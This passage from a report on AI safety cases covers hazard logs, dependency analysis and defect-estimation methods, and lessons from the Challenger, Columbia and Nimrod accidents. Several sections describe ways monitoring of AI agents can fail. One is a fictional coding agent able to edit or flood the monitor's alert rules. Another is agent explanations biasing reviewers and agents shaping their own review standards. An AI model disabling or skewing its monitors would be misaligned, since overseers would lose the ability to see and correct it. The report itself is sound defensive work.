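The developer should reopen a closure in a marked row only if there is reason to think the dependency has failed, or if the closure counted on another safeguard that has the same dependency. Reopening everything in a marked row would mean reopening the whole log, because every safeguard needs electricity. Suppose the team accepted the checker's 1% miss rate in finding 31 because the monitor would catch most of the frauds the checker missed. Their shared base model undermines that reason, so the team should reopen finding 31. Finding 17 covers only whether traffic reaches the monitor, so it can stay closed unless someone has misused the credential.

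The developer could then knowingly accept the higher joint risk or reduce the dependency by having an employee phone the supplier before any large payment to a new bank account.

Filling in a matrix also takes less work than checking every pair and group of three among forty findings. With 25 dependencies, the matrix has only 1,000 cells, and one row can show a group of any size.

The matrix can include only the dependencies that the team knows about. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the programs shared a specification, but the coincident failures came from difficulties that nobody had listed. The best way to find such overlaps is to run both safeguards on the same cases and count the joint failures. Suppose the developer tries 1,000 new frauds and each safeguard misses ten. If the safeguards failed independently, the expected number of frauds missed by both would be 0.1. If both miss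 the same four, they clearly share a weakness, even if nobody has identified it yet.

Showing that two safeguards rarely fail together takes much more testing than showing that each rarely fails. Under the 3/*n* rule, about 300 clean trials would show that one safeguard misses less than 1% of frauds, so 600 trials would cover both. The developer would need about 30,000 trials without a joint miss to show directly that both safeguards miss the same fraud less than once in 10,000. Nobody had run those trials. Management instead multiplied the two 1% figures, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify this assumption at the extreme reliability required of life-critical software.

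### Dependent failures in cars and modular safety cases

Car manufacturers already do much of this work under ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Its dependent-failure analysis covers common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one component's failure causes another's. In the fictional deployment, a cascading failure would occur if the coding agent flooded the monitor with traffic and the monitor then stopped sending alerts about invoices.

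ISO 26262 lets a manufacturer divide a strict safety requirement between two redundant components and develop each to a less demanding level, but only if the components are sufficiently independent. The same condition should apply when a gap is closed by accepting a weak safeguard because another one will compensate. If an analysis later finds that both could fail from the same cause, the reason for accepting the lower standard no longer holds.

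In a modular safety case, engineers divide the argument into modules that different teams can maintain. Each module has an interface that lists the claims it offers to other modules and the claims and assumptions it needs from them. An interface contract records how a claim from one module meets a need of another. For example, the monitoring module might include the claim that alerts arrive within 6 minutes if traffic stays below a stated volume, and the payments module might rely on that claim. If the coding team's new tool pushes traffic above the limit, the contract shows that someone has to reopen the payments argument.

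Each contract can be valid while the combination is unsafe. The payments module might have one contract with the monitoring module and another with the payment checker's module, and neither contract would have to state that the monitor and the payment checker use the same base model. To catch this, each interface has to list the base model as a dependency, and someone with the authority to reopen other teams' closures has to compare the interfaces across the whole safety case.

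## How do reviewers find what nobody has examined?

A hazard log, like a dependency matrix, can be incomplete. Reviewers knowingly leave some things out because an area is out of scope, they have no access to it, or they have no way to test it. Other things are missing because nobody has thought of them.

In the fictional deployment, the reviewers checked 4 of the 20 tool connections. They had no access to the bank's systems and no test of how the on-call employee responds at 3 a.m. They can list these gaps, and management can give each one an owner and a budget. But suppose the coding agent also has permission to edit the file that holds the monitor's alert rules. If nobody has noticed this, nobody can list it. Reviewers need methods for finding such gaps that don't start from the existing list, and some estimate of how much they are still missing.

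### What an empty list means

If a log has no open findings, the system may be safe, or the reviewers may have looked at very little of it. Companies that inspect software documents have long had this problem. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) describes one common rule, which is to inspect a document again if the number of defects found is far from the historical average, because a high number suggests a poor document and a low number suggests a poor inspection. The rule is reliable only if most documents have about the same density of defects. Otherwise, a careless inspection of a bad document can find a normal number of defects. Other companies set a minimum number of defects per page, which may tempt inspectors to stop once they reach it.

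A better remedy is to report findings together with coverage, the share of the system that the reviewers reached. Suppose three reviews of the 20 tool connections each end with no open findings. With the uniform prior used earlier for the similar connections, the results mean quite different things:

| Connections checked | Open findings | Expected faulty connections among the rest |
|---|---|---|
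| 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 of 20 | 0 | 0.8 of 10 |
| 2 of 20 | 0 | 4.5 of 18 |

Reviewers also have to state what a coverage figure is a share of. A team that checked every connection on a weekday afternoon has covered 100% of the connections but only a small part of the week. No percentage can include hazards nobody has thought of, so coverage accounts only for the areas reviewers knowingly left out.

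A log with only "open" and "closed" statuses usually has no entry for a requirement nobody has examined. Reviewers can make such requirements visible by giving them their own status. When Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues examined AI developers' published safety arrangements in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), they marked each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown, and turned every "unknown" into a request for specific information.

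### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then catching a second batch. If many of the second batch have marks, the population is probably small. Software engineers have borrowed this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many faults a review has missed.

Suppose reviewers A and B search the same system separately. A finds 12 faults, B finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, so together they have found 16. B found 6 of A's 12 faults, which suggests that B finds about half of all faults. B's 10 faults would then be half of the total:

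estimated total = (found by A × found by B) / found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

About four faults are therefore still undiscovered. This estimate assumes that every fault is equally easy to find and that the reviewers worked independently. It will be too low if they confer, because they will find more of the same faults, and too high if they specialise in different kinds of fault, because they will find fewer in common.

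Shared blind spots can make the estimate far too low. Suppose a system has 20 obvious faults and 20 obscure ones, and each of two reviewers finds 70% of the obvious faults but only 10% of the obscure ones. On average, each reviewer finds 16 faults, 10 of which the other also finds. The formula gives 16 × 16 / 10, or about 26 faults, when there are 40. Together the reviewers have found 22 faults, so they expect about 4 more, but 18 remain.

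Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for separately written programs. In the extreme case, neither reviewer can see a certain kind of fault, and the system could contain five or five hundred such faults without changing the estimate.

### How accurate are these estimates?

Briand and colleagues tested six capture–recapture formulas on eight versions of software requirements documents, each with 15 to 29 known defects. Software professionals at NASA had inspected the documents, working individually. The formulas tended to underestimate the total number of defects. Briand and colleagues considered a typical error of more than 20% too large for practical use, and by that standard no formula was satisfactory with fewer than four inspectors. With three, the best formula was typically 27% too low. Some others came closer on average but occasionally produced enormous overestimates.

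Capture-recapture estimates can be too low or too high. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, reported underestimation, which they attributed to assumptions that software development does not fully meet. *Evaluation of capture recapture models* used documents from a student project with naturally occurring defects, and found that the estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after two.

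A poor estimate of the total number of defects can still lead to the right decision. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) cite a literature review in which inspections found an average of only 57% of defects, and they use this figure as one possible standard for passing an inspection. In one example, inspectors find 20 of a document's 30 defects, but the capture-recapture formula estimates a total of 24. The inspectors therefore believe they have found 83% of the defects when they have found 67%. They are still right to pass the document, because both figures are above 57%.

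El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. The best formula, Chapman's variant, led to better decisions than the usual practice of never inspecting a document twice. But blind spots that reviewers share can reverse a decision. In the example with 40 faults, the reviewers have found 55%, which is below the standard, but the formula's estimate is about 86%.

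The method is therefore better at warning that many faults remain than at showing that few do. If two reviewers find almost entirely different faults, they have probably missed many others, but if they find the same ones, they may have found nearly everything or may share a blind spot. The count also ignores severity, so the four missing faults could be spelling mistakes or ways to lose control of an agent. After a decade of research on the method, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* concluded that it still needed experience from real applications.

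### NASA's margin for unknown and underappreciated risk

NASA researchers have tried to estimate the missing risk rather than the number of missing faults. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett explain that a calculated risk can be too low because some risks are unknown (nobody has identified them) and others are underappreciated (people know about them but underestimate them). Most of their paper comes from a chapter in the second volume of NASA's *System Safety Handbook* (2014).

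Estimates of the chance of losing a Space Shuttle crew on one flight varied enormously:

| When analysts made the estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| 1982 | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 |
| 1983 | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Between 1 in 90 and 1 in 61 |

NASA changed the Shuttle over these years, so the later figures do not directly show how wrong the earlier ones were. Benjamin and colleagues therefore used a risk model that NASA engineers had developed after the 2003 Columbia accident and applied to the Shuttle as it was at each earlier flight. They compared the engineers' results with what the model would have given without the knowledge gained from the Challenger and Columbia accidents.

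Just before the 25th flight, on which Challenger was lost, the risk was about five times what a detailed analysis at the time would have predicted. Before the 87th flight, it was about three times what such an analysis would have predicted. Both figures compare one model result with another, because nobody can observe the true risk of a single flight.

Benjamin and colleagues found similar ratios elsewhere. A 1975 American study predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had had three in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one per 5,000, four times the predicted rate. Three accidents are too few for a precise comparison, but Benjamin and colleagues say two of them had causes the 1975 study left out.

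They recommend that a new system leave a margin for this hidden risk, with a size that depends on how the organisation designed and managed the system:

| Hidden risk as a multiple of calculated risk | Typical conditions |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and evidence that its risk has levelled off |
| About 1 | A new system with little time pressure, familiar technology, and safety ahead of cost and schedule |
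| About 2 | Conditions between those above and below, such as new technology and time pressure but safety still ahead of cost |
| About 4 | New technology, significant time pressure, a hierarchical organisation, and cost or schedule at least as important as safety |
| Up to 9 | New technology far beyond the organisation's experience, under extreme time pressure |

If the limit applies to the total risk, the calculated part has to stay below:

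limit / (1 + multiple)

In the earlier portfolio with one dominant risk, the repair reduced the calculated total to 0.4 in 1,000 per year, below management's limit of 1 in 1,000. If the hidden risk were 4 times the calculated total, it would add 1.6 in 1,000 and bring the overall risk to 2 in 1,000, twice the limit, even though management had accepted every hazard on the list.

Benjamin and colleagues offer these multiples as guidelines, based mostly on spaceflight data. The multiples apply only when the calculation covers all the important known risks, so a developer cannot leave out a hazard on purpose and count on the margin to cover it.

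Benjamin and colleagues assume that reducing known risk also reduces hidden risk, but only if the fixes are broad. After the Columbia accident, for example, NASA began inspecting the Shuttle in orbit for foam damage, which could also reveal damage from tiny meteoroids. Suppose instead that the engineers in the portfolio example make narrow repairs that halve the calculated risk to 0.2 in 1,000. If they apply the same multiplier again, they get a total of 1 in 1,000 and appear to meet the limit. But the hidden risk is still 1.6 in 1,000, so the real total is 1.8 in 1,000. After narrow fixes, the margin for hidden risk should therefore stay the same in absolute terms.

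Benjamin and colleagues classify both Shuttle accidents as underappreciated rather than unknown risks, because people at NASA already knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter. A search for new hazards would not have helped much, so reviewers also need to check the evidence for rating a known hazard as minor.

### Starting without the developer's list

In an independent hazard analysis, reviewers first receive only a description of the system and its use. They write their own list of hazards, lock it so that nobody can revise it, and then compare it with the developer's hazard log. Reviewers who read the log first will probably spend most of their time checking its entries.

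Carlucci and colleagues give a reason for this order. When an AI agent submits code with an explanation, a human reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to confirm the agent's stated intention instead of judging the code independently. They argue this can happen even to a careful reviewer with plenty of time. They did not measure the effect and were discussing code rather than safety cases, but a developer's hazard log could easily influence a reviewer in the same way.

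Any hazards that the reviewers listed and the developer did not may be gaps in the safety case. Comparing the lists also shows how many of the developer's hazards the reviewers missed, and the overlap allows a rough capture–recapture estimate of how many hazards neither group found. If everyone learned about hazards from the same few papers, the estimate will again be too low.

Reviewers can also write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, as outside reviewers have done with a Google DeepMind safety argument. A search for defeaters usually follows the structure of the developer's argument, whereas a counter-case starts with a harm and works backwards. For the fictional deployment, the top claim might be "a fraudulent payment will go through this quarter and nobody will notice in time". To support it, the reviewer has to ask how every alert could fail. One way is for someone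 to change the alert rules, so the reviewer has to check who can edit them and would find that the coding agent is among those who can.

A review of the payments agent might have missed this hazard, because it starts with a different agent's permissions. The developer can now remove the permission or explain why it is harmless. If the author fails to build a convincing counter-case, that is some evidence of safety, but how much depends on the author's skill, access and motivation.

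### Asking who controls what

The hazard in the counter-case could occur without any component failing. Someone had given the coding agent its permission, and the monitor would have followed its edited rules correctly. System-theoretic analysis is a family of methods for finding such hazards. Analysts diagram the people, software and policies that control a system, then look for control that is missing, late or conflicting.

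Carlucci and colleagues applied three such methods to a typical AI developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code internally. They reconstructed the developer's arrangements from public documents, including several companies' safety frameworks.

A System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) treated the published frameworks as an early design and checked whether somebody was responsible for each task. It found about 50 points where the arrangements were incomplete or inconsistent. Four tasks had no named person or team: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk, reporting incidents, and pausing or restricting the system. The documents named somebody who could expand the agent's deployment but nobody who could cut it back. The companies may have assigned these duties privately, so the gaps in the public record don't prove that nobody does the work.

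With Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), reviewers looked for ways a control action could be unsafe. Stopping an agent is normally safe, but it doesn't help if the order comes after the harm. This can happen even if the alert, the employee and the stop command each work as designed, because the alert may wait in a queue, or company procedure may delay a decision after staff recognise the problem.

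The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) helps analysts see how ordinary variation in people's work can combine into a hazard. Carlucci and colleagues found four such patterns. In the first, the agent's explanations influence the people reviewing its code. In the second, staff gradually grant exceptions, delete alert rules that rarely catch anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each change is reasonable, but pressure to work faster weakens every safeguard at once. In the third, the company upgrades the model while the monitor is still calibrated for the old one. In the fourth, the agent's code and tests accumulate until reviewers are judging its new work against standards it helped write.

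Carlucci and colleagues say that component-by-component methods are poorly suited to such findings. An analyst who lists how each part can fail may miss a hazard that arises when every part works. But the researchers set aside fault trees and similar methods on theoretical grounds and did not run them on the same system. Their study therefore shows what system-theoretic methods can find, but not how much a good conventional analysis would have missed.

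The hazards are also unconfirmed, because Carlucci and colleagues had no access to a developer's operational data. They say that other analysts would plausibly have produced different lists, and they discarded two patterns as unrealistic or as ordinary software quality problems. A developer could check most of the remaining patterns quickly, because it already knows who can restrict a deployment, how long a stop order takes, and how many exceptions staff have granted since the last review.

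### Risks between the categories

AI developers organise much of their safety work by risk category, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. A risk that fits none of the categories may have no test, threshold or owner. Maynard calls important risks left out in this way "orphan risks" in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (Future of Being Human).

His main example is persuasion. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, listed it as one of four tracked categories, each rated from low to critical. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion because it had limited the framework to severe harms, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company said it would deal with persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse, for which it published no thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI covered "harmful manipulation"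 in a new document written in response to Californian and European rules.

Maynard sees little evidence that the danger suddenly increased in between, and attributes the category's return mainly to regulators. He identifies four factors that help determine whether a risk stays in a company's own framework: whether people can measure it, how severe it is, whether outsiders can audit it, and how much addressing it would hurt the company's competitive position. Severity is a good reason to prioritize a risk, but ease of measurement is a much worse one, because a serious risk can be hard to measure.

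After OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework for extreme harms, persuasion was in the same position as a hazard closed as "out of scope", even though OpenAI did not ignore it. Such a framework has to leave some things out, but a reviewer can look for the omitted risks by comparing lists written for different purposes, such as the company's framework and its regulatory filings, and asking who is now responsible for each risk that appears on only one of them.

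A risk can also go unexamined because it spans two categories, even when both remain on the list. Suppose an AI agent talks an employee into revealing a password and then uses it to break into a server. The team that tests persuasion may find the agent only mildly persuasive, and the cyber team may find that the agent cannot break in without a password. Both results can be below their thresholds even though the combination is dangerous.

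### When can the search stop?

A developer can try to show that the chance of encountering something new is small, without having to show that nothing remains. This matters because developers may object that no amount of searching will ever be enough, since somebody can always ask for one more search.

The statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate this chance in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The estimate is the number of kinds of result seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If rare failures are still appearing for the first time, others probably remain. Suppose the fictional developer runs 2,000 test sessions that resemble real use, and six kinds of failure each occur once. The estimated chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure is 6/2,000, or 0.3%.

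In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) recommend this figure for deciding when to release software. They call it a conservative upper bound, but the bound holds only on average. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common bugs, the average estimate after 25 observations was 29.3%, and the average true figure was 27.7%. But the estimate was too low in 47% of the samples, so a developer relying on a single sample would have underestimated the risk almost half the time.

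Developers also tend to check the estimated chance of a new failure repeatedly and stop testing when it looks low enough, so they may stop when it is low only by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, provide an upper limit on this chance that remains valid under repeated checking. The developer chooses a tolerable chance of a new failure, such as 0.1%, and a confidence level, such as 95%, then checks the limit after every session and stops as soon as it falls below 0.1%. Li and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, testing will eventually stop and has at most a 5% chance of stopping too early.

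Their definition of "new" is flexible, so a developer can choose to count a failure as new only if its existing fixes would not have dealt with it. The result then measures how often real use would produce a failure that those fixes do not cover, which a list of closed gaps cannot show.

This works well for frequent, recognisable failures in ordinary use. The basic method requires test sessions drawn from the same mix of tasks as real use. Li and colleagues extend it to known differences between testing and real use, but an attacker can choose tasks that nobody expected. Someone also has to recognise each failure. The limit treats all failures alike, so a 0.1% chance could refer to a badly formatted invoice or a catastrophe. With 2,000 sessions a day, a 0.1% limit would still allow about two new failures on the first day.

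For rare and severe harms, the developer has to rely more on independent hazard analysis, counter-cases and system-theoretic methods, none of which has a statistical stopping rule. The developer can still decide in advance when to stop. For example, it could keep bringing in new teams with different backgrounds until two in a row find no hazard that would change the decision. The number two is arbitrary, and both teams could share a blind spot. But under this rule the developer has to continue while teams are still finding serious hazards, and a reviewer can't demand more work without limit. If the budget runs out first, management can restrict the agents to uses that the teams have examined.

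## What happened in accidents where the status of a finding was mistaken for safety?

In three well-documented aerospace accidents, somebody had already recorded the hazard, so a longer search for hazards would probably not have saved the crews. Before each accident, people treated the status of the hazard's record as if it showed how dangerous the hazard was. The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after hot gas leaked through a joint in a booster rocket. Columbia, another Shuttle, broke up in 2003 after insulating foam punched a hole in its wing. An RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006.

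### Challenger: closed five days before launch

Each of the Shuttle's two boosters was a stack of steel segments filled with solid fuel. At each joint, two rubber O-rings kept the hot gas in, and the second ring backed up the first. Morton Thiokol built the boosters, and NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center managed the project and tracked its problems.

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight in November 1981, but nobody entered this in the Marshall Space Flight Center's tracking system. In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint as a single point of failure, because tests showed that its metal parts could move far enough apart to disable the second O-ring, which was the backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so managers signed a waiver. Long afterwards, some tracking documents still listed the joint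 as having a backup.

After more damage in February 1984, a problem report stated that no remedial action was necessary. Thiokol had calculated that gas could erode an O-ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in the laboratory. In April 1985, a ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed. Gas also eroded the joint's second ring, but it held.

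Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, responded with a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, the constraint applied until engineers had resolved the problem or shown that it would not occur on the next flight. But Mulloy told the Commission that a constraint meant presenting the data at the next readiness review, while Brian Russell, an engineer at Thiokol, thought it meant that nobody could launch until everyone agreed the problem was under control.

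| Date | What happened to the record | What was happening to the seals |
|---|---|---|
| July 1985 | Mulloy imposed the constraint | Engineers had just found the ring that never sealed |
| July 1985 to January 1986 | Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row | Gas eroded O-rings on four of the six |
| 6 December 1985 | Russell wrote a memo giving 17 reasons for closure | Thiokol's task force was still testing ideas for a fix |
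| 10 December 1985 | Thiokol asked Marshall to close the problem | Thiokol said a full solution would take some time |
| 23 January 1986 | An entry said the problem "is considered closed" | The boosters still had the old joint design |
| 28 January 1986 | Challenger launched | A joint in the right booster failed |

The request for closure seems to have started at Marshall. Russell testified that in a December telephone conference, Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for six months or more. When the chairman asked why Thiokol would close a problem it was still trying to fix, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Marshall's director of engineering wanted the closures, but the director was not on the call, so this account is second-hand. The same director had written in September that the seals needed priority attention.

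The closure entry cited a letter from Thiokol and a Thiokol report on improving the seals, according to testimony before the Commission. The report, from August 1985, was a plan for future work, so the problem would have stayed open under the NRC's rule for planned actions.

Mulloy and a colleague testified that the closure was an error. They said they had rejected Thiokol's request, but the staff who ran the tracking system had entered the closure anyway. At readiness reviews, a quality representative normally told managers which problems were open. This problem was marked closed, so nobody raised it. More senior officials had never known about the constraint. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported the Commission's finding that Jesse Moore, who headed the final readiness review, was unaware that Mulloy had imposed and waived it.

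The closure mattered because it removed one of the last routine occasions for someone other than Mulloy to ask about the seals. It may have changed little else. Mulloy had already waived the constraint six times and testified that he waived it for Challenger too, although the Commission found no record of this. If the entry had stayed open, he would probably have given the same reasons for flying.

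Meanwhile, the danger had probably grown. Marshall blamed the April 1985 failure on a leak test that could miss a bad seal because its pressure was too low, so it raised the pressure. This improved the test, but the Commission found that higher pressure also blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings. Nozzle O-rings were damaged on 12% of flights at the original pressure, 56% after a first increase and 88% after a second.

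The finding had also not been applied to similar parts. The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint, one of those that workers assembled at the launch site. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, put it to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had been wrong for the nozzle joint, the one for the field joint was suspect too. Nuclear inspectors raise the same issue when they ask about extent of condition.

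The Commission recommended a new joint design and a stronger, more independent safety organisation. It also wanted NASA to have a policy for imposing and removing launch constraints, so that a project manager could no longer impose a constraint and then remove it without senior managers knowing.

### Columbia: a hazard filed under maintenance

Pieces of insulating foam came off the Shuttle's external fuel tank on almost every flight, although the design requirements did not allow this. When the first Shuttles came back with dents in their heat-resistant tiles, staff treated it as a serious concern. But the orbiters kept returning safely and technicians kept repairing the tiles. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that managers came to regard foam loss as a "turnaround" problem, a matter of getting the orbiter ready for its next flight.

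In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the bipod ramp, a wedge where the orbiter's nose was attached to the tank, and hit one of the boosters. NASA had classified earlier known losses from this ramp as in-flight anomalies, which called for a resolution before the next flight. This time, managers only asked the tank project to find the cause, and they let the deadline slip until after Columbia's next launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board connected the decision to keep flying with pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station on time.

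On 16 January 2003, foam from the same ramp hit Columbia's left wing. Engineers were worried, but managers believed that foam could not seriously damage an orbiter. The seven astronauts died during re-entry on 1 February.

"Turnaround" accurately described the repair work, meaning that technicians could make the orbiter fit to fly again. Managers also took it to mean that the next piece of foam could not destroy an orbiter, a belief they based on the record of safe returns.

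That record was weaker evidence of safety than it looked. Of the 112 flights before Columbia's last one, 111 had returned. Even if all 111 were fair tests of the danger from foam, the 3/*n* rule would only put the chance of foam destroying an orbiter below about 2.7% per flight, with 95% confidence. A 2.7% risk is high, and most of those flights did not test the dangerous case. Investigators eventually identified six earlier flights on which foam had come off this ramp. Six safe returns cannot rule out a 39% chance of disaster each time, because even at that risk all six flights would return safely about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). The true chance may have been far lower, but showing this would have required analysis or tests that fired foam at a wing.

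The dents in returning orbiters were also evidence against the managers' view, because they showed that the tank was shedding foam, which its designers had not intended. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Challenger commission, had called the same reasoning about O-rings "a kind of Russian roulette", because each safe flight encouraged NASA to lower its standards for the next.

Even after all those repairs, NASA did not fully understand why foam came off the tank and had no qualified way to check installed foam for defects without damaging it, according to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Findings*. Repairing tiles could not solve either problem. The Board also found that the Shuttle programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support, even when they had the tools for a better assessment.

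The Board recommended that NASA stop the tank from shedding debris, toughen the orbiter and develop ways to inspect and repair it in space. It also called for an independent technical authority to decide what counts as an anomaly and to have sole power to waive technical requirements. Managers who also had a schedule to meet had previously made both decisions.

After the Columbia accident, an independent task group judged that NASA had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the next flight, according to BTW Media. When Discovery launched in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off a different part of the tank. NASA had dealt with the bipod ramp but had not removed the wider hazard of falling foam, so it had to stop flying again and change another part of the design.

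### Nimrod: complete, with the fire hazard still open

RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) attributed the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on an exposed hot pipe. Haddon-Cave had led the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Unlike the Shuttles, the Nimrod had a formal safety case, which its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared for the Ministry of Defence. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

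The work was unfinished. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, which reproduces the Review's executive summary, says that BAE had left 40% of the hazards in the hazard log "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The two groups overlap, so together they make up less than 70% of the hazards. H73, the risk of fire around the hot pipe, was in both.

At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the Ministry and its independent adviser, QinetiQ, the impression that it had finished the job. The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash* reports the Review's finding that BAE's team leader was not open about the large gaps. But the Ministry could have discovered them by reading the log. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the Ministry accepted the safety case with little review or challenge. Ministry staff later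 classified H73 as "Tolerable" on a basis the Review considered manifestly inadequate.

According to the Review, so few people looked because of a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", since it had flown successfully for 30 years. If everyone already believes that an aircraft is safe, they treat its safety case as a document to finish and an open hazard as only missing paperwork.

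The aircraft changed during those 30 years. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* lists design flaws dating from 1969, 1979 and 1989. The last came with equipment for refuelling in the air, which gave fuel a new way to reach the hot pipe, so flights before 1989 could provide no evidence about that route. In November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The Review said this should have been a "wake up call", according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*.

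BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in its procedures and apologised. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* records that BAE also said nobody would ever finally determine the cause of the accident. The exact source of the fuel is less certain than the rest of the account, but the criticism of the safety case does not depend on it, because the log would have been just as incomplete if XV230 had landed safely.

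Haddon-Cave recommended replacing safety cases with "risk cases" that are succinct, easy to understand and written largely in-house. The new name would have reminded authors to look for danger instead of collecting evidence for a conclusion they already held. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to *5 Years on from Haddon-Cave* (2014) by the Military Aviation Authority, an aviation safety regulator within the Ministry.

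### Three different mistakes

Each accident involved a different mistake about the status of findings. On Challenger, staff marked a problem closed although the repair was only planned. On Columbia, managers put foam in a category that made it look harmless, and justified this by pointing to earlier safe flights. The entries marked "Open" in the Nimrod log were accurate, but BAE presented the whole safety case as finished.

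| Mistake | What people took as proof of safety | What an outsider could have checked |
|---|---|---|
| Closure of paperwork | The word "closed" | Whether the evidence cited for closure describes a change to the system or only a plan |
| Acceptance by precedent | A run of safe outcomes | How many of those outcomes tested the dangerous case |
| Completion by declaration | A finished report | How many hazards in the log are still open or unclassified |

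The Nimrod mistake would have been the easiest to catch, because anyone with the log could have counted the open entries in an afternoon. Someone could have caught the Challenger mistake by looking up a single report. Acceptance by precedent is much harder to catch from the records alone, because each entry can follow the rules and describe the repair correctly. The reviewer has to know enough about the hazard to say which flights were real tests.

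Reliance on precedent was also a major cause of the other two accidents. Mulloy could keep waiving the constraint because earlier boosters had survived erosion, and the Ministry did not press BAE because earlier Nimrods had landed safely. Better rules for closing log entries would not have changed the belief, in either case, that a good record proves safety. A project that fixes its log but keeps that belief could repeat all three accidents. NASA's later margin for unknown and underappreciated risk addresses the belief directly.

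### What accident cases cannot show

People choose these cases as examples because they ended in disaster. Nobody holds an inquiry when a manager closes a finding on sound evidence, or closes one on weak evidence and nothing goes wrong. The three accidents show that a fatal hazard can remain when a finding's status is reassuring, even in experienced organisations, but not how often this happens or how much more dangerous a weak closure is than a strong one.

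Suppose two companies have each closed 10,000 findings, and investigators study ten accidents at each company. At both, eight accidents followed a closure based only on a plan, and two followed a closure based on a tested fix.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Closures based only on a plan | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Closures based on a tested fix | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Accidents per 1,000 plan-only closures | 4 | 1 |
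| Accidents per 1,000 tested closures | 0.25 | 1 |

Plan-only closures are 16 times as dangerous as other closures in company A, but no more or less dangerous in company B. The two companies' accident files would still look the same, because the companies differ only in the closures that nobody investigated.

NASA's managers made a similar error the night before Challenger's launch, when they discussed whether cold weather affected the O-rings. They compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage and saw no pattern. When the Commission added the undamaged flights, it found that O-rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

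Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. In October 1985, a Thiokol manager began a report on the seal work with the word "HELP!". To judge the people who ignored him, a reader would need to know how many equally alarmed reports they received about problems that never hurt anyone.

The inquiries' explanations are also open to dispute. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent years in the Challenger archives, expecting to show that managers had broken the rules. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* recounts that she instead came to argue that NASA's procedures allowed waivers, and that people following them had gradually come to see the damage as normal. If she is right, stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have grounded the Shuttle.

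A company can collect the evidence that inquiries lack by checking a random sample of its closed findings to see whether each fix exists and works. If all the fixes in a sample of 50 do, the company can be 95% confident that fewer than about 6% of its closures are unsound.

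## What have outside reviews of AI developers' safety arguments found?

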